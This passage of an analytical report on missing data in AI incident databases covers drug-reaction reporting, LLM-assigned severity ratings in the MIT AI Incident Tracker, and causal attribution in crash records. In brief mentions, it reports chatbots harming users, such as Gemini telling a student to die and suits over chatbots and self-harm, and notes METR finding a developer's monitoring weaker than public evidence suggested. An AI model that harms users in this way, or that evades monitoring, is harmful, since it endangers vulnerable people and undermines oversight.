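Serious reports were more complete than other reports in three of the four countries and less complete in the fourth. Even in the US data, the pattern did not hold for every field. The country of the event was missing from 9% of serious reports but only 4% of the others.

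Differences of this size would distort the recorded share of severe incidents if they applied to severity. Suppose 20% of incidents are severe. If a database recorded severity as unevenly as the US database records age, the recorded odds of severe harm would be 1.8 times the true odds, and about 31% of incidents with a recorded severity would be severe. If it recorded severity as unevenly as the Canadian database records the reason for taking the drug, that share would be about 16%.

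Part of the US pattern may come from how reports are classified. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A disproportionality analysis of adverse event reports for givinostat* that the US database has codes for serious outcomes but none for non-serious ones. A report with hardly any information is unlikely to have one of these codes, so it ends up among the non-serious reports and makes that group look less complete. Serious reports could therefore be more complete than non-serious ones even if reporters took equal care over serious and minor reactions.

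Chen and colleagues studied 321 US reports on givinostat, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Of these, 257 (80%) had no outcome code. The researchers counted these reports as non-serious in their comparisons, which records missing data as a real value, although they warn that the label means only "no documented serious outcome". This makes the serious share 64 out of 321, or 20%. Complete-case analysis doesn't help, because every recorded code is for a serious outcome, so dropping the 257 reports would leave a serious share of 100%.

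The choice also affects comparisons between side effects. Chen and colleagues found that 15% of reports of a falling platelet count were serious, against a baseline of 30% for the drug. Falling platelet counts may in fact be serious less often, but the same result would appear if doctors more often reported them as a laboratory value without saying what happened to the patient.

A field that is blank in one version of a database can appear filled in another. Dedefo and colleagues found the outcome field nearly 100% complete in the US data, while Chen and colleagues, who used the FDA's quarterly files, found it mostly empty. The two studies covered different drugs, but a likely explanation is that one version displays a missing code as "non-serious".

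### Different reporters, opposite results

Oh, Baek and colleagues (2019) conducted the largest study of who files the reports, *Differential completeness of spontaneous adverse event reports*. They scored 228,848 South Korean reports from 2016 on a 100-point scale and called those above the overall median well documented. Reports of serious reactions were less likely than others to be well documented when they came from hospitals and clinics (odds ratio 0.71), but more likely when they came from manufacturers (1.34). Both odds ratios are adjusted for the patient's age and sex and for the assessment of whether the drug caused the reaction.

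The direction also varied by profession within hospitals and clinics. Doctors documented serious reactions better than minor ones (1.39), while nurses documented them worse (0.51). Nurses filed most of the hospital reports, which helps explain why the overall result for hospitals was below 1.

Manufacturers filed 71% of the serious reports, but only 7% of manufacturers' reports were well documented, compared with 80% of hospitals' reports. An analyst who ignored who filed each report could therefore find that serious reports were poorly documented simply because manufacturers filed so many of them. Something similar may have happened in Canada, where Dedefo and colleagues suggest that most serious reports came through manufacturers.

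Two smaller studies used very similar methods and reached opposite conclusions. *Quality of Spontaneous Reports of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Salvador, Monteiro and colleagues, 2022) examined all 425 reports that one regional unit in Portugal received between January 2017 and October 2019. A complete report needed five mandatory items, such as the dates of the drug and the reaction, and at least three of four recommended ones. 18% of serious reports met this standard, compared with 28% of non-serious ones, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.595 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.98). The paper cites a French study of 613 reports from general practitioners, in which serious reports had higher odds of being complete, with an odds ratio of 1.70 (1.04 to 2.76). The two confidence intervals do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

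In South Africa, reports of fatal adverse drug reactions score higher for completeness than other reports, but much of the difference seems to come from the outcome field. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* (Matlala, Lubbe and Steyn, 2023) analysed 8,438 reports from 2017 with a score that starts at 1 and falls with each missing item. Fatal cases averaged 0.570 and all others 0.440. A missing outcome cuts the score by 30%, and 63% of all reports had the outcome "unknown", whereas someone who reports a death normally gives the outcome. Among reports with a known outcome, deaths averaged 0.62 and recoveries 0.66.

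Hospital stays are also serious, but reports of them had an average completeness of only 0.432. In these data, completeness does not rise steadily with severity, so a finding about deaths may not apply to serious injuries.

The South African data also contain the most direct evidence on blank severity fields. The seriousness field was blank in 44% of reports, while 4,714 reports were marked "serious" and only 68 "not serious". Complete-case analysis would drop the blank reports and put the serious share at 99%. Manufacturers have to report serious reactions, which raises the share, but many reporters probably skipped the question when nothing serious had happened. If so, the blank reports were milder than the rest. South Korea's form makes the question compulsory, and Oh and colleagues found no blanks in that field.

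### What carries over to AI

The drug studies mostly measure whether age, dose or dates are missing from reports whose seriousness is known, but in AI databases severity itself is often missing. A reporter who leaves out a patient's age may also leave out the severity, but these studies cannot show how strongly the two omissions are correlated.

Doctors and manufacturers answer set questions on a form, and a regulator may contact them for more information. Most AI incident records are instead based on news articles, and journalists choose what to include. A death or serious injury is usually the reason for the story, so a journalist who knows about one will rarely omit it. An article that mentions no injury is therefore more likely to describe a milder incident, at least where the harm would have been visible by the time of writing. This is an inference from how journalists choose what to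 report, and nobody has tested it on AI incident records.

The finding most likely to carry over is that, within one database, reports with blank severity can be milder than the recorded ones in one source and more severe in another. In the example table, the 350 news reports with blank severity may well be milder than the recorded ones, of which 10% are severe. The 50 official reports with blank severity could be worse than the recorded ones, of which 20% are severe, if the field is blank because an investigation is still open or a company has asked for confidentiality. A single assumption about all 400 blanks would not allow for this difference.

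### Why fields fill up or stay empty

Serious harms are more likely to be investigated by professionals. Dedefo and colleagues note that regulators' staff often contact the reporter of a serious drug reaction for further details. Matlala and colleagues add that seriously ill patients are often in hospital, where follow-up is better and records are fuller. Police, crash investigators and courts can similarly gather details after a serious AI incident, while a minor one, such as a chatbot's mistaken restaurant recommendation, is rarely investigated.

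Lawsuits can fill in missing fields in incident records, but settlements can leave other fields empty. Families whose children died after confiding in chatbots have sued the developers, and their claims put details of the safeguards and conversations on public record. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle such lawsuits, according to a CNN report that Mengesha and colleagues cite. A settlement ends a case before trial, so evidence that a court might have made public can stay private.

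Liability gives companies a reason to disclose little about an incident, and a stronger reason when the harm is greater. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies that provided or deployed the systems. US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and holds them liable for misleading statements. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

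Companies' disclosures also follow their own exposure more closely than the harm to other people. Their filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings had already disclosed. That month, changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings disclosed no matching risk before or after. A company's silence about such an incident is therefore weak evidence that it was minor.

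Withheld facts can make the public picture look better than the full one. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report and, after seeing examples withheld from the public version, judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than public evidence suggested. Redaction does not always have this effect. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four AI companies, METR stated that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, except where it said so explicitly. Readers of a public version cannot tell whether the missing material would change the picture unless someone with access to it tells them.

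Records of severe incidents can be more complete than records of minor ones in some fields and less complete in others. A death is hard to conceal, so severity is likely to be known. The cause and the model version may be harder to obtain after a death than after a trivial error, because they bear on who has to pay. The cause may also be uncertain. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* notes that fatal cases are often clinically complex, so it can be hard to establish whether the device was responsible. An analyst who finds that severity is well recorded for fatal incidents therefore can't assume that cause and version are too.

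### Facts that arrive late

Some missing fields are filled in only after a later death or a lawsuit reveals the facts. There has been less time for this to happen with recent incidents, so they can look milder than older ones even when severity hasn't changed.

In this invented example, each group has 100 incidents, of which 20 are severe. Severity is clear immediately for 10 of the severe incidents, after six months for another 5, and after 18 months for the last 5. The other 80 incidents are recorded as not severe from the start.

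| Time since the incidents | Recorded as severe | Recorded as not severe | Blank | Recorded severe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 18 months | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20.0% |
| 6 to 18 months | 15 | 80 | 5 | 15.8% |
| Less than 6 months | 10 | 80 | 10 | 11.1% |

The severe share seems to have almost halved. If the database provisionally listed the unresolved incidents as "minor" instead of leaving their ratings blank, the severe share in the newest group would appear to be 10%, and the analyst would see no blanks indicating that anything was missing.

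A database that never updates its records avoids the false trend but keeps the error. If the records in all three groups had stayed as they were on the first day, each group would show 11.1%. The OECD monitor stops adding articles to an event after four days, which may cause a different error. Mengesha and colleagues note that coverage of an incident can continue for months or years, and that later articles may become separate entries. The first entry could then keep its mild rating while a second, later-dated entry records the death.

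Uncertain dates make this hard to correct. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents. For the other 865, they had to use the date listed in a database. An analyst who groups incidents by age will therefore put some in the wrong age group.

Whole reports also arrive late. If the serious ones come first, this has the opposite effect on recent data. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, studied 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers have 30 days to report an event once they learn of it. The figures in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* imply that at least 7% of death reports, 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports were late.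 By this measure, death reports tend to arrive sooner.

However, reports on high-risk devices were late more often than those on low-risk devices (22.4% versus 6.9% of reports with usable dates). Three manufacturers filed more than half of all late reports, which may explain much of the difference. The researchers could not establish why manufacturers reported late, though some news reports have described companies withholding reports for years.

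Even the overall rate of lateness depends on how the analyst treats missing or invalid dates. HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects* puts the share of late reports at about 3 in 10, but that figure includes 685,094 reports without valid dates, which may have been on time. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late.

An analyst can distinguish late reports from late details by comparing saved copies of an AI incident database. With copies from January and July, the analyst can count how many of the previous year's incidents were added in between, and how many existing records received a first severity rating or a higher one. If ratings mostly rise as records age, the newest incidents are probably more severe than their current ratings show. A fair comparison would then use records of the same age, for example each incident's record six months after it happened.

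## What happens when a language model fills in the severity?

A language model can rate the severity of every incident in a database, even when none of the reports states how bad the harm was. The ratings don't supply the missing facts, and they make it hard for an analyst to tell which ratings are based on evidence. The main example is the MIT AI Incident Tracker. It covers 1,600 incidents, while human annotators have rated severity for about 100 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page.

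### How the tracker rates an incident

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, described the tracker's pipeline, the series of automated steps that turns reports into ratings. For each incident, the software sends two requests to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic:

1. The model reads the AIID reports on the incident, summarises them, lists the harms they mention and classifies the type of risk and its cause.
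2. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of the listed harms in each category.

The second request contains only structured information about the harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports led to misclassifications. This should stop an alarmist article from inflating the rating of a trivial event. But the second request cannot correct an omission in the first. If the list includes no financial harm, the second request doesn't show whether the articles ruled out a loss or never mentioned money.

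The tool also stores a short reason for every classification and gives each incident a confidence rating, which reflects whether the reports contained enough information. More recent data exports also include notes on missing information. But the confidence rating covers the whole incident, even though reports on a fatal crash may clearly establish the deaths and contain nothing about the cost. The company Arcola AI now runs the pipeline, so some details may have changed since Mylius described it.

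### The scale

The AI Incident Tracker (2025) originally scored severity from 0 to 10, but in June 2025 it switched to a scale from 1 to 5 with revised definitions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page now lists 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten of them come from CSET's work and include physical harm, financial loss, environmental damage and privacy. The tracker's team later added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

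MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the tracker, published thresholds for the ten-category version of the scale that it used in a survey of experts. The tracker's current thresholds may differ in some details.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | None to under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
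| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

An incident that kills one person is "severe" on the CSETv0 scale but only "substantial" on the tracker's scale. Even within that scale, Mylius does not claim that a given level is equally bad in every category.

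### Agreement with human raters

In April 2025, Mylius reported that spot-checks suggested about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Some ratings differed by more. The tracker then used the 0–10 scale, so the 20% figure does not carry over to the current five levels, where one point is a much bigger step.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents, then discussed their differences and reached a consensus. The researchers used two measures to compare eight language models' ratings with this consensus.

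Exact match is the share of ratings on which two raters choose the same level. It treats a disagreement between 1 and 2 the same as one between 1 and 5. It can also be misleadingly high when most ratings are the same, because two raters who nearly always answer "1" will usually agree.

Quadratic weighted kappa deals with both problems. It squares the difference between the two ratings, so large disagreements count for much more than small ones, and it compares the result with chance:

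weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each rate 100 items, giving level 2 to ten of them and level 1 to the rest. If only four items get level 2 from both raters, the raters disagree on 12 items, and their exact match is 88%. If each had picked ten items at random, they would have disagreed on about 18. Kappa is therefore 1 − 12/18, or 0.33.

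The two human reviewers had a kappa of 0.31 for severity, which is usually labelled "fair" agreement. Several models had a kappa at least as high when compared with the consensus, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 had the highest. The researchers also ran each model three times on the same incidents to check how often its answers stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across severity and four other sets of labels. Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, at 69%, despite its strong result on severity.

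The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the tracker's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two experts, but those experts agreed only modestly. The comparison also favours the models, because it measures each model against a consensus that the reviewers reached after discussion, while the human baseline measures agreement between two individuals who could both make mistakes.

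In a simplified example with two possible ratings, two reviewers each independently match the consensus 80% of the time. They then match each other only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that matches the consensus 70% of the time beats this human baseline, although it is less accurate than either reviewer.

The sample is also very small. Its 100 severity ratings come from ten incidents, each rated on ten harm types, so they carry less information than ratings of 100 separate incidents would. The pilot did not test the three newer harm categories.

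### Humans and models read the same incomplete reports

The reviewers had instructions to use only the AIID reports and ignore anything else they knew about an incident. This makes the comparison with the models fair, but the consensus then describes what the reports support, which may not be what happened. If a crash victim died after the last article appeared, a human and a model would agree on the wrong level, "minor", which is for injuries without deaths.

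Missing information can lower or raise agreement. Mylius attributes some of the widest disagreements to sparse or inconsistent reports, and the 2026 pilot lists incomplete reports among the likely reasons the reviewers differed. But if the instructions require everyone to choose "negligible" when a report mentions no harm, they will easily agree on a report with no information.

Testing the accuracy of severity ratings requires facts that the raters did not have. Researchers could have a model rate incidents using only articles from the first week, then compare the ratings with later court records. They could also delete the sentences about harm from well-documented reports and check whether the model flags the missing information. The deletion test would show how the model handles missing information, but not how severe the incidents were when the original reports lacked it.

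### When "negligible" means "not reported"

The tracker counts unreported harm as "negligible", so a level 1 for financial harm may mean that nobody lost money, that someone lost less than $10,000, or that the value is missing because the articles never mentioned money.

The rule is sensible for some categories. Articles about a deepfake video rarely mention environmental damage because there was none, and marking it "unknown" in every such record would be pointless. When a harm would have been visible and newsworthy, the lack of any report is good evidence that it didn't happen. That evidence is much weaker for financial loss, psychological harm or a privacy breach, which victims may keep to themselves or not discover for months. The ratings are therefore likely to understate these harms more than others.

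Human annotators could mark an incident's severity as "unclear/unknown" instead of choosing a level. On the AI Incident Database's CSETv0 page, 16 incidents have that label and 46 are "negligible". If the annotators had followed the tracker's rule and put all 16 in the lowest level, the number of negligible incidents would have risen by about a third, to 62.

The rule also affects trends. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page reported that harm from toxic and malicious content had become more severe over seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year. That may be true, but the number of "negligible" ratings would also fall if journalists began to describe harmful content in more detail, or if AIID received more incidents of this type.

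One of the tracker's charts sorts incidents by their highest rating in any category. This prevents an irrelevant "negligible" in one category from hiding a serious harm in another, but it also means that a single inflated rating can make an incident look more severe than it was. Suppose the model wrongly raises 2% of ratings that should be level 1, and that its errors in the 13 categories are independent. About 23% of incidents with no harm above level 1 would then have at least one inflated rating. Unreported harms lower the highest rating, but we can't assume that this cancels out the inflation.

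### What 1,166 ratings at level 1 show

Disguised blanks can end up in later research. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses a June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents from the tracker. Of these, 1,166 (78%) are rated 1 for direct financial harm, and 10 are rated 5.

For those 1,166 incidents, we can infer only that the pipeline found no direct financial loss above the lowest level in the reports. At most 332 incidents, or 22%, have a higher rating. This doesn't show that the other 78% cost less than $10,000, because the count does not separate small losses from missing information. If the reports on 600 of the 1,166 never mentioned money, for example, up to 37% of the remaining 898 incidents would have a rating above 1.

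The ten ratings at level 5 also need checking. Under MIT FutureTech's thresholds, each of those incidents would have caused at least $100 billion in direct losses. Either the tracker applies different thresholds or some of these ratings are probably wrong.

The export has three severity ratings for each harm type. Direct ratings cover harm the incident itself caused, and indirect ratings cover secondary harm. Inferred ratings cover further harm that the model deduces from information about the incident. In a voice-cloning scam, for example, the direct harm might be the $50,000 a company transferred to the fraudster, and the indirect harm the contracts it lost afterwards. If an article mentions that the fraudster contacted dozens of other companies, the model might infer further losses. An earlier tracker page from MIT describes the direct and indirect scores as covering reported harm, so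 the inferred ratings go furthest beyond the evidence.

These inferred ratings give some evidence about the blanks. Giudici and colleagues calculate a score that rises as more incidents receive high ratings. For financial harm, the score is 0.306 for direct ratings and 0.368 for inferred ones, the widest gap of any harm type. For physical harm, the two scores are almost equal, at 0.273 and 0.277. We would expect this pattern if journalists usually report injuries but often leave out financial losses. The evidence is weak, though, because the inferred ratings are a model's guesses. The 2026 pilot collected only one rating per harm type, so it did not check inferred ratings separately.

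The study's main result is a ranking of harm types by concentration, meaning how unequally each type's incidents are spread among the five severity levels. Giudici and colleagues measure this with Lorenz curves and Gini indices, tools usually applied to income inequality within a country. Environmental harm ranks first, followed by damage to infrastructure and property. The researchers suggest that a high rank may help to identify harms that need closer attention.

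Disguised blanks probably explain much of that ranking. An index of this kind is high when nearly all incidents have the same level, whichever level that is. The first of the study's two main indices is 0.461 for environmental harm, and it would be 0.462 if every incident had level 1 for direct, indirect and inferred environmental harm. Environmental harm therefore appears to rank first because the reports hardly ever mention any. The second index puts the ten harm types in exactly the reverse order of their direct severity scores.

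Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not by itself mean greater severity or more frequent harm. They also note that the export has columns for confidence and missing information, but they do not use them in their scores. The analysis would be more informative about priorities if it separated "no harm" from "not reported".

### One value hides the uncertainty

Statisticians use the term "imputation" for filling in a missing value with an estimate. A language model that rates severity from a report with too little information is doing single imputation, because it produces one estimate and the database stores it like any other value. The total can be badly wrong even if most of the values are correct.

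Suppose the same-rate completion of the example table is correct, so 20% of the blank official reports and 10% of the blank news reports are severe. If a model has to fill in these 400 blanks and the text contains no other clues, "not severe" is the more likely answer for every report. A model that always chooses the more likely answer will be right for 355 of the 400 reports, or 89%. But it will miss all 45 severe incidents, so its estimate of the severe share will be 8.5%, the same as the simple count, instead of 13.0%.

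The result will also look too precise. A statistics program that treats all 1,000 ratings as known gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, or a range from 6.8% to 10.2%. The true share of 13.0% is well outside this range. The margin was 2.8 points with only the 600 recorded ratings, so the extra precision comes entirely from the 400 ratings that the model guessed.

The model could instead give each report a probability of being severe. In this example, those probabilities would add up to the correct total of 45 severe incidents. Multiple imputation uses such probabilities to fill the blanks several times and shows how much the conclusion varies. Asking a model the same question three times is no substitute, because it may follow the same rule and answer "negligible" each time, even when it has no information about the harm.

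A language model can use clues in real reports that a table of sources leaves out. For example, an article may describe a high-speed collision without mentioning injuries. Severity is more likely to be missing at random once the analyst takes the full text into account. But if a company keeps a serious injury out of every article, the model has no evidence of it.

### Allowing the model to answer "indeterminate"

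Mengesha and colleagues use a language model in a way that leaves more of the uncertainty visible. Their pipeline checks whether each incident involves a particular group and a particular harm, such as an injury from a self-driving car, but does not rate severity. The model labels each part of the question "true", "false" or "indeterminate", and they instruct it to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" in doubtful cases.

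The model also gives a lower and an upper estimate of how many times the harm occurred. The software calculates the lower total by adding the lower estimates for incidents that clearly match, and includes uncertain matches only in the upper total. It does not report a trend if either period being compared has fewer than three clear matches. In the chatbot and self-harm case study, the 12 clear matches in AIID for 2025 gave a range of about 10,000 to 110,000 occurrences, which is so wide that readers are unlikely to mistake it for a precise count.

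Mengesha and colleagues treated the model as one more rater and compared it with three or four human raters on each of two topics. This is fairer than comparing it with a consensus. On whether an incident fully matched the question, the average kappa between the model and a human was 0.69 for self-driving cars and 0.81 for chatbots, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 between two humans. On the harm part of the self-driving question, which is the closest to a judgement about severity, kappa was only 0.51 between the model and a human, compared with 0.80 between humans. The researchers warn that they had too few raters and only one run of one model, so these figures are a basic check.

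An "indeterminate" answer can also have several causes. By default, the model receives only the incident's title, short description and the parties involved, so the missing fact may be in an article it wasn't given. If the software gets no reply after three attempts, it records "indeterminate" too. A better pipeline would store these reasons separately. For severity, it could offer "no harm", "harm not reported" and "harm reported but amount unclear" as separate answers in each category.

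### The case for model ratings

Human annotation still can't realistically replace the model, because AIID keeps growing and CSET's annotators have stopped. Without a model, most incidents would have no severity rating, and analysts would have to rely on a small set of older cases that may not resemble recent ones.

Models also make it practical to revise a severity scale. When the tracker's definitions changed in June 2025, the project reclassified every incident it had already rated, so old and new ratings used the same definitions. Human annotators would have needed months to do this and might have interpreted the definitions inconsistently. The ratings stay comparable only if the project reclassifies the full database whenever it changes the model or the instructions, because otherwise a change in the software could be mistaken for a change in harm.

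Some of the tracker's other labels depend less than severity does on facts that articles leave out. Booth (2026) used these labels in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* to report that incidents involving malicious actors had risen eightfold since 2022. An article about a scam nearly always makes clear that it was a scam, even if it omits how much the victims lost. The count still reflects what journalists cover, but fewer of the labels behind it are guesses about missing information than is the case for severity.

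The model's stored explanations may be the most useful feature for an analyst worried about blanks. The analyst could search the explanations for the 1,166 incidents rated level 1 for direct financial harm, using phrases such as "no financial loss reported" to separate incidents with no reported loss from those with confirmed small losses. A person should then check a random sample against the original articles, because a model's explanation can be wrong and may not reflect how it reached the rating. The confidence ratings and missing-information notes could help the analyst choose which other records to read first.

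## What can be said about causes when the cause is unknown?

Even when the exact cause of an incident is unknown, an analyst can often establish that an AI system was involved, and sometimes that it contributed to the harm. Establishing that the harm would not have happened without the system is much harder. A field labelled "cause" can mix these three claims, so a count of "AI-caused" incidents may mean different things in different databases.

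### Involved, contributing or necessary

A crash in Philadelphia shows the difference. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford hit two stationary cars on a highway, and both of their drivers died. The Ford was running BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, published its findings on this crash and a similar one in San Antonio as *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

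| Claim | In the Philadelphia crash | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system was involved | Yes, BlueCruise was on | Data from the car |
| It contributed to the harm | Yes, the driver probably relied on it too much | An investigation of the driver, the car and the road |
| The harm would not have happened without it | Unknown | Knowledge of how the same drive would have gone without BlueCruise |

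The driver was also impaired by alcohol or cannabis, had probably been using a phone, and was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. NTSB announced its finding that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes. That finding does not settle the third claim, because without BlueCruise the driver might have watched the road and braked in time, or might have crashed anyway.

The answer to the third claim may be unattainable, as Paeth and colleagues put it, even if the logs are complete. In their example, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is also unclear when the problematic parts of that algorithm came into use, so an analyst cannot simply compare the accusations made before and after their introduction.

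The third claim is sometimes easier to test for a group of incidents than for one. NTSB describes a study that compared crash rates for cars with partial automation and similar cars with only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. Partial automation did not lower the crash rate. This kind of comparison needs data on cars without the system, which an incident database does not contain.

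Databases also differ in which claim they consider when deciding what to include. AIID's editors make a tentative judgement about the third claim before they accept a record. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires only that an automated system was on shortly before the crash, so a report to NHTSA establishes only the first claim.

### How databases record doubt about causes

The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, the MIT causal labels and the Agent Incident Registry each record uncertainty about causes differently.

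| Scheme | What it classifies | How it records doubt | What an analyst still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | Technical failures | "Known" or "potential" | Whether annotators ruled out a failure they did not list |
| MIT causal labels | Entity, intent and timing | "Other" | Sometimes, whether the answer is unclear or a different one |
| Agent Incident Registry | The AI's role in the event | A separate "debatable" flag | How likely each alternative role is |

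GMF annotators save excerpts from the source reports and the reasoning behind each label, according to Paeth and colleagues. If a court later publishes a company's logs, an editor can check that reasoning and change a "potential" failure to "known". But even a "known" label means only that the technical failure contributed to the incident, not that the harm would have been avoided without the failure.

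The MIT scheme records whether an AI or a human caused the harm, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the harm arose before or after the system's deployment. Each field also has the option "other". For intent, "other" means that the source does not make the answer clear, so it is equivalent to a blank. For entity, it covers both ambiguous cases and cases with some other cause, such as a power cut. An analyst who drops every "other" from the entity field would therefore discard some real answers along with the blanks.

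Choosing one main entity also hides shared causes. An annotator could reasonably label the Philadelphia crash "human" because the driver was impaired and speeding. A search for incidents caused by AI would then miss the crash, even though overreliance on automation contributed to it.

*The Agent Incident Registry* separates events in which an AI agent acted from those in which a person acted on its output or someone attacked the AI. Its curators flagged the AI's role as debatable in 113 of 487 records (23%). Among records in which the agent acted, 33% involved actual harm to someone rather than a demonstration that harm was possible. Depending on how the debatable records are classified, this share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%.

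The range is wide partly because the share of records involving actual harm differs so much between roles. Of the 36 records in which a person acted on an AI's output, 31 (86%) involved actual harm, so moving even a few records from one role to another can change how harmful agents appear to be.

### When investigators concentrate on severe incidents

Establishing that an AI system contributed to an incident usually takes an investigation, and few incidents get one. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that most incidents in AIID have no official investigation report. The database began recording formal responses from developers and deployers in 2023, but only 5.8% of the incidents added after that had one.

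Severe incidents are more likely to be investigated. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, regulators published detailed reports, and a researcher used these reports and other material to identify 24 sources of risk.

If causes are known mainly for severe incidents, statistics on causes will be distorted. Statisticians call this verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in medical testing in 1983. Doctors often reserve a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, for patients who test positive on a cheaper test. Most confirmed cases are then patients who tested positive, so the cheaper test seems to miss very few cases.

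In incident data, severity plays the part of the cheaper test and the investigation plays the part of the biopsy. This invented example has 1,000 incidents, separate from the 1,000 reports in the example table:

| | Severe | Minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Investigated | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Investigated, with AI as the main cause | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| AI share of investigated incidents | 50% | 25% | 42% |
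| Estimated number caused mainly by AI | 100 | 200 | 300 |

AI was the main cause in 100 of the 240 investigated incidents, or 42%. If uninvestigated incidents resemble investigated ones of the same severity, this figure is too high for all incidents, because two-thirds of the investigations concerned severe incidents, which make up only a fifth of the total. Counting every uninvestigated incident as "not AI" gives 100 out of 1,000, or 10%, but the causes of those 760 incidents are unknown.

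The correction applies the AI share at each severity level to all incidents at that level. Half of the 200 severe incidents is 100, and a quarter of the 800 minor ones is 200. The estimate is therefore 300 out of 1,000, or 30%.

The effect on severity is even larger. Of the 100 incidents that investigators attributed mainly to AI, 80 were severe. After reweighting, 100 out of 300 are severe, or 33%. An analyst who used only investigated incidents would conclude that AI failures are usually severe, when most may be minor.

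Some results, such as the odds ratio, need no correction. The odds that AI was the main cause are 1 to 1 for severe incidents and 1 to 3 for minor ones, so the odds ratio is 3 both before and after reweighting. For the same reason, a logistic regression on complete cases remains valid when blanks depend on only one of the two fields.

The correction assumes that the cause is missing at random given severity, meaning that among incidents of the same severity, the chance of an investigation is unrelated to whether AI was the main cause. This assumption would fail if investigators chose minor incidents because they already suspected the AI. If AI was the main cause in only 10% of the 720 uninvestigated minor incidents, instead of 25%, it would be the main cause of 192 incidents overall (19%), and 52% of those would be severe.

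The estimate also depends heavily on the 80 investigated minor incidents, because each represents ten. Even if investigators chose them at random, the 95% margin of error around the 30% would be about 7 percentage points either way. Investigating more minor incidents would reduce this margin much more than investigating the remaining 40 severe ones.

### Crash reports to the US road safety regulator

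The crash reports that companies send to NHTSA under its Standing General Order lack information needed at every stage of this reasoning. They cover automated driving systems, which are designed to do all the driving under certain conditions, and Level 2 systems, such as BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot, which assist a driver who must supervise them.

The automation status field can show at most that a driving automation system was involved in a crash, not that it caused the crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the field as the highest-level system that was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A car at 70 mph covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so the driver may have taken over well before the impact.

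The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation, examined reports on highly automated vehicles and excluded 25% of them because the vehicle was off public roads, a person was driving it, or there was no crash (IIHS, 2026). It judged 78% of the remaining crashes to be less severe than those that human drivers typically report to police. That left about 17% of the original reports for a comparison with human drivers. IIHS wants companies to state which level of automation was in use immediately before impact.

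Companies can also answer "Unknown, see Narrative" when asked which system was on. NHTSA leaves these reports out of its charts and puts incidents with no reported system type in a separate file. Its summary page does not give a count of them. An analyst who downloads only the two main files will miss these incidents, because the omission leaves no blank fields in those files.

#### Unknown injuries and redacted narratives

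Level 2 reports have recorded injury severity poorly from the start. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, covered 392 Level 2 crashes, according to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA First Report on Autonomous Driving Releases Data, Raises New Questions*. NHTSA had injury information for 98 of them, of which 11 involved serious injury or death. Severity was missing for the other 75%. Complete-case analysis gives a severe share of 11%, while dividing by all 392 crashes gives 3%.

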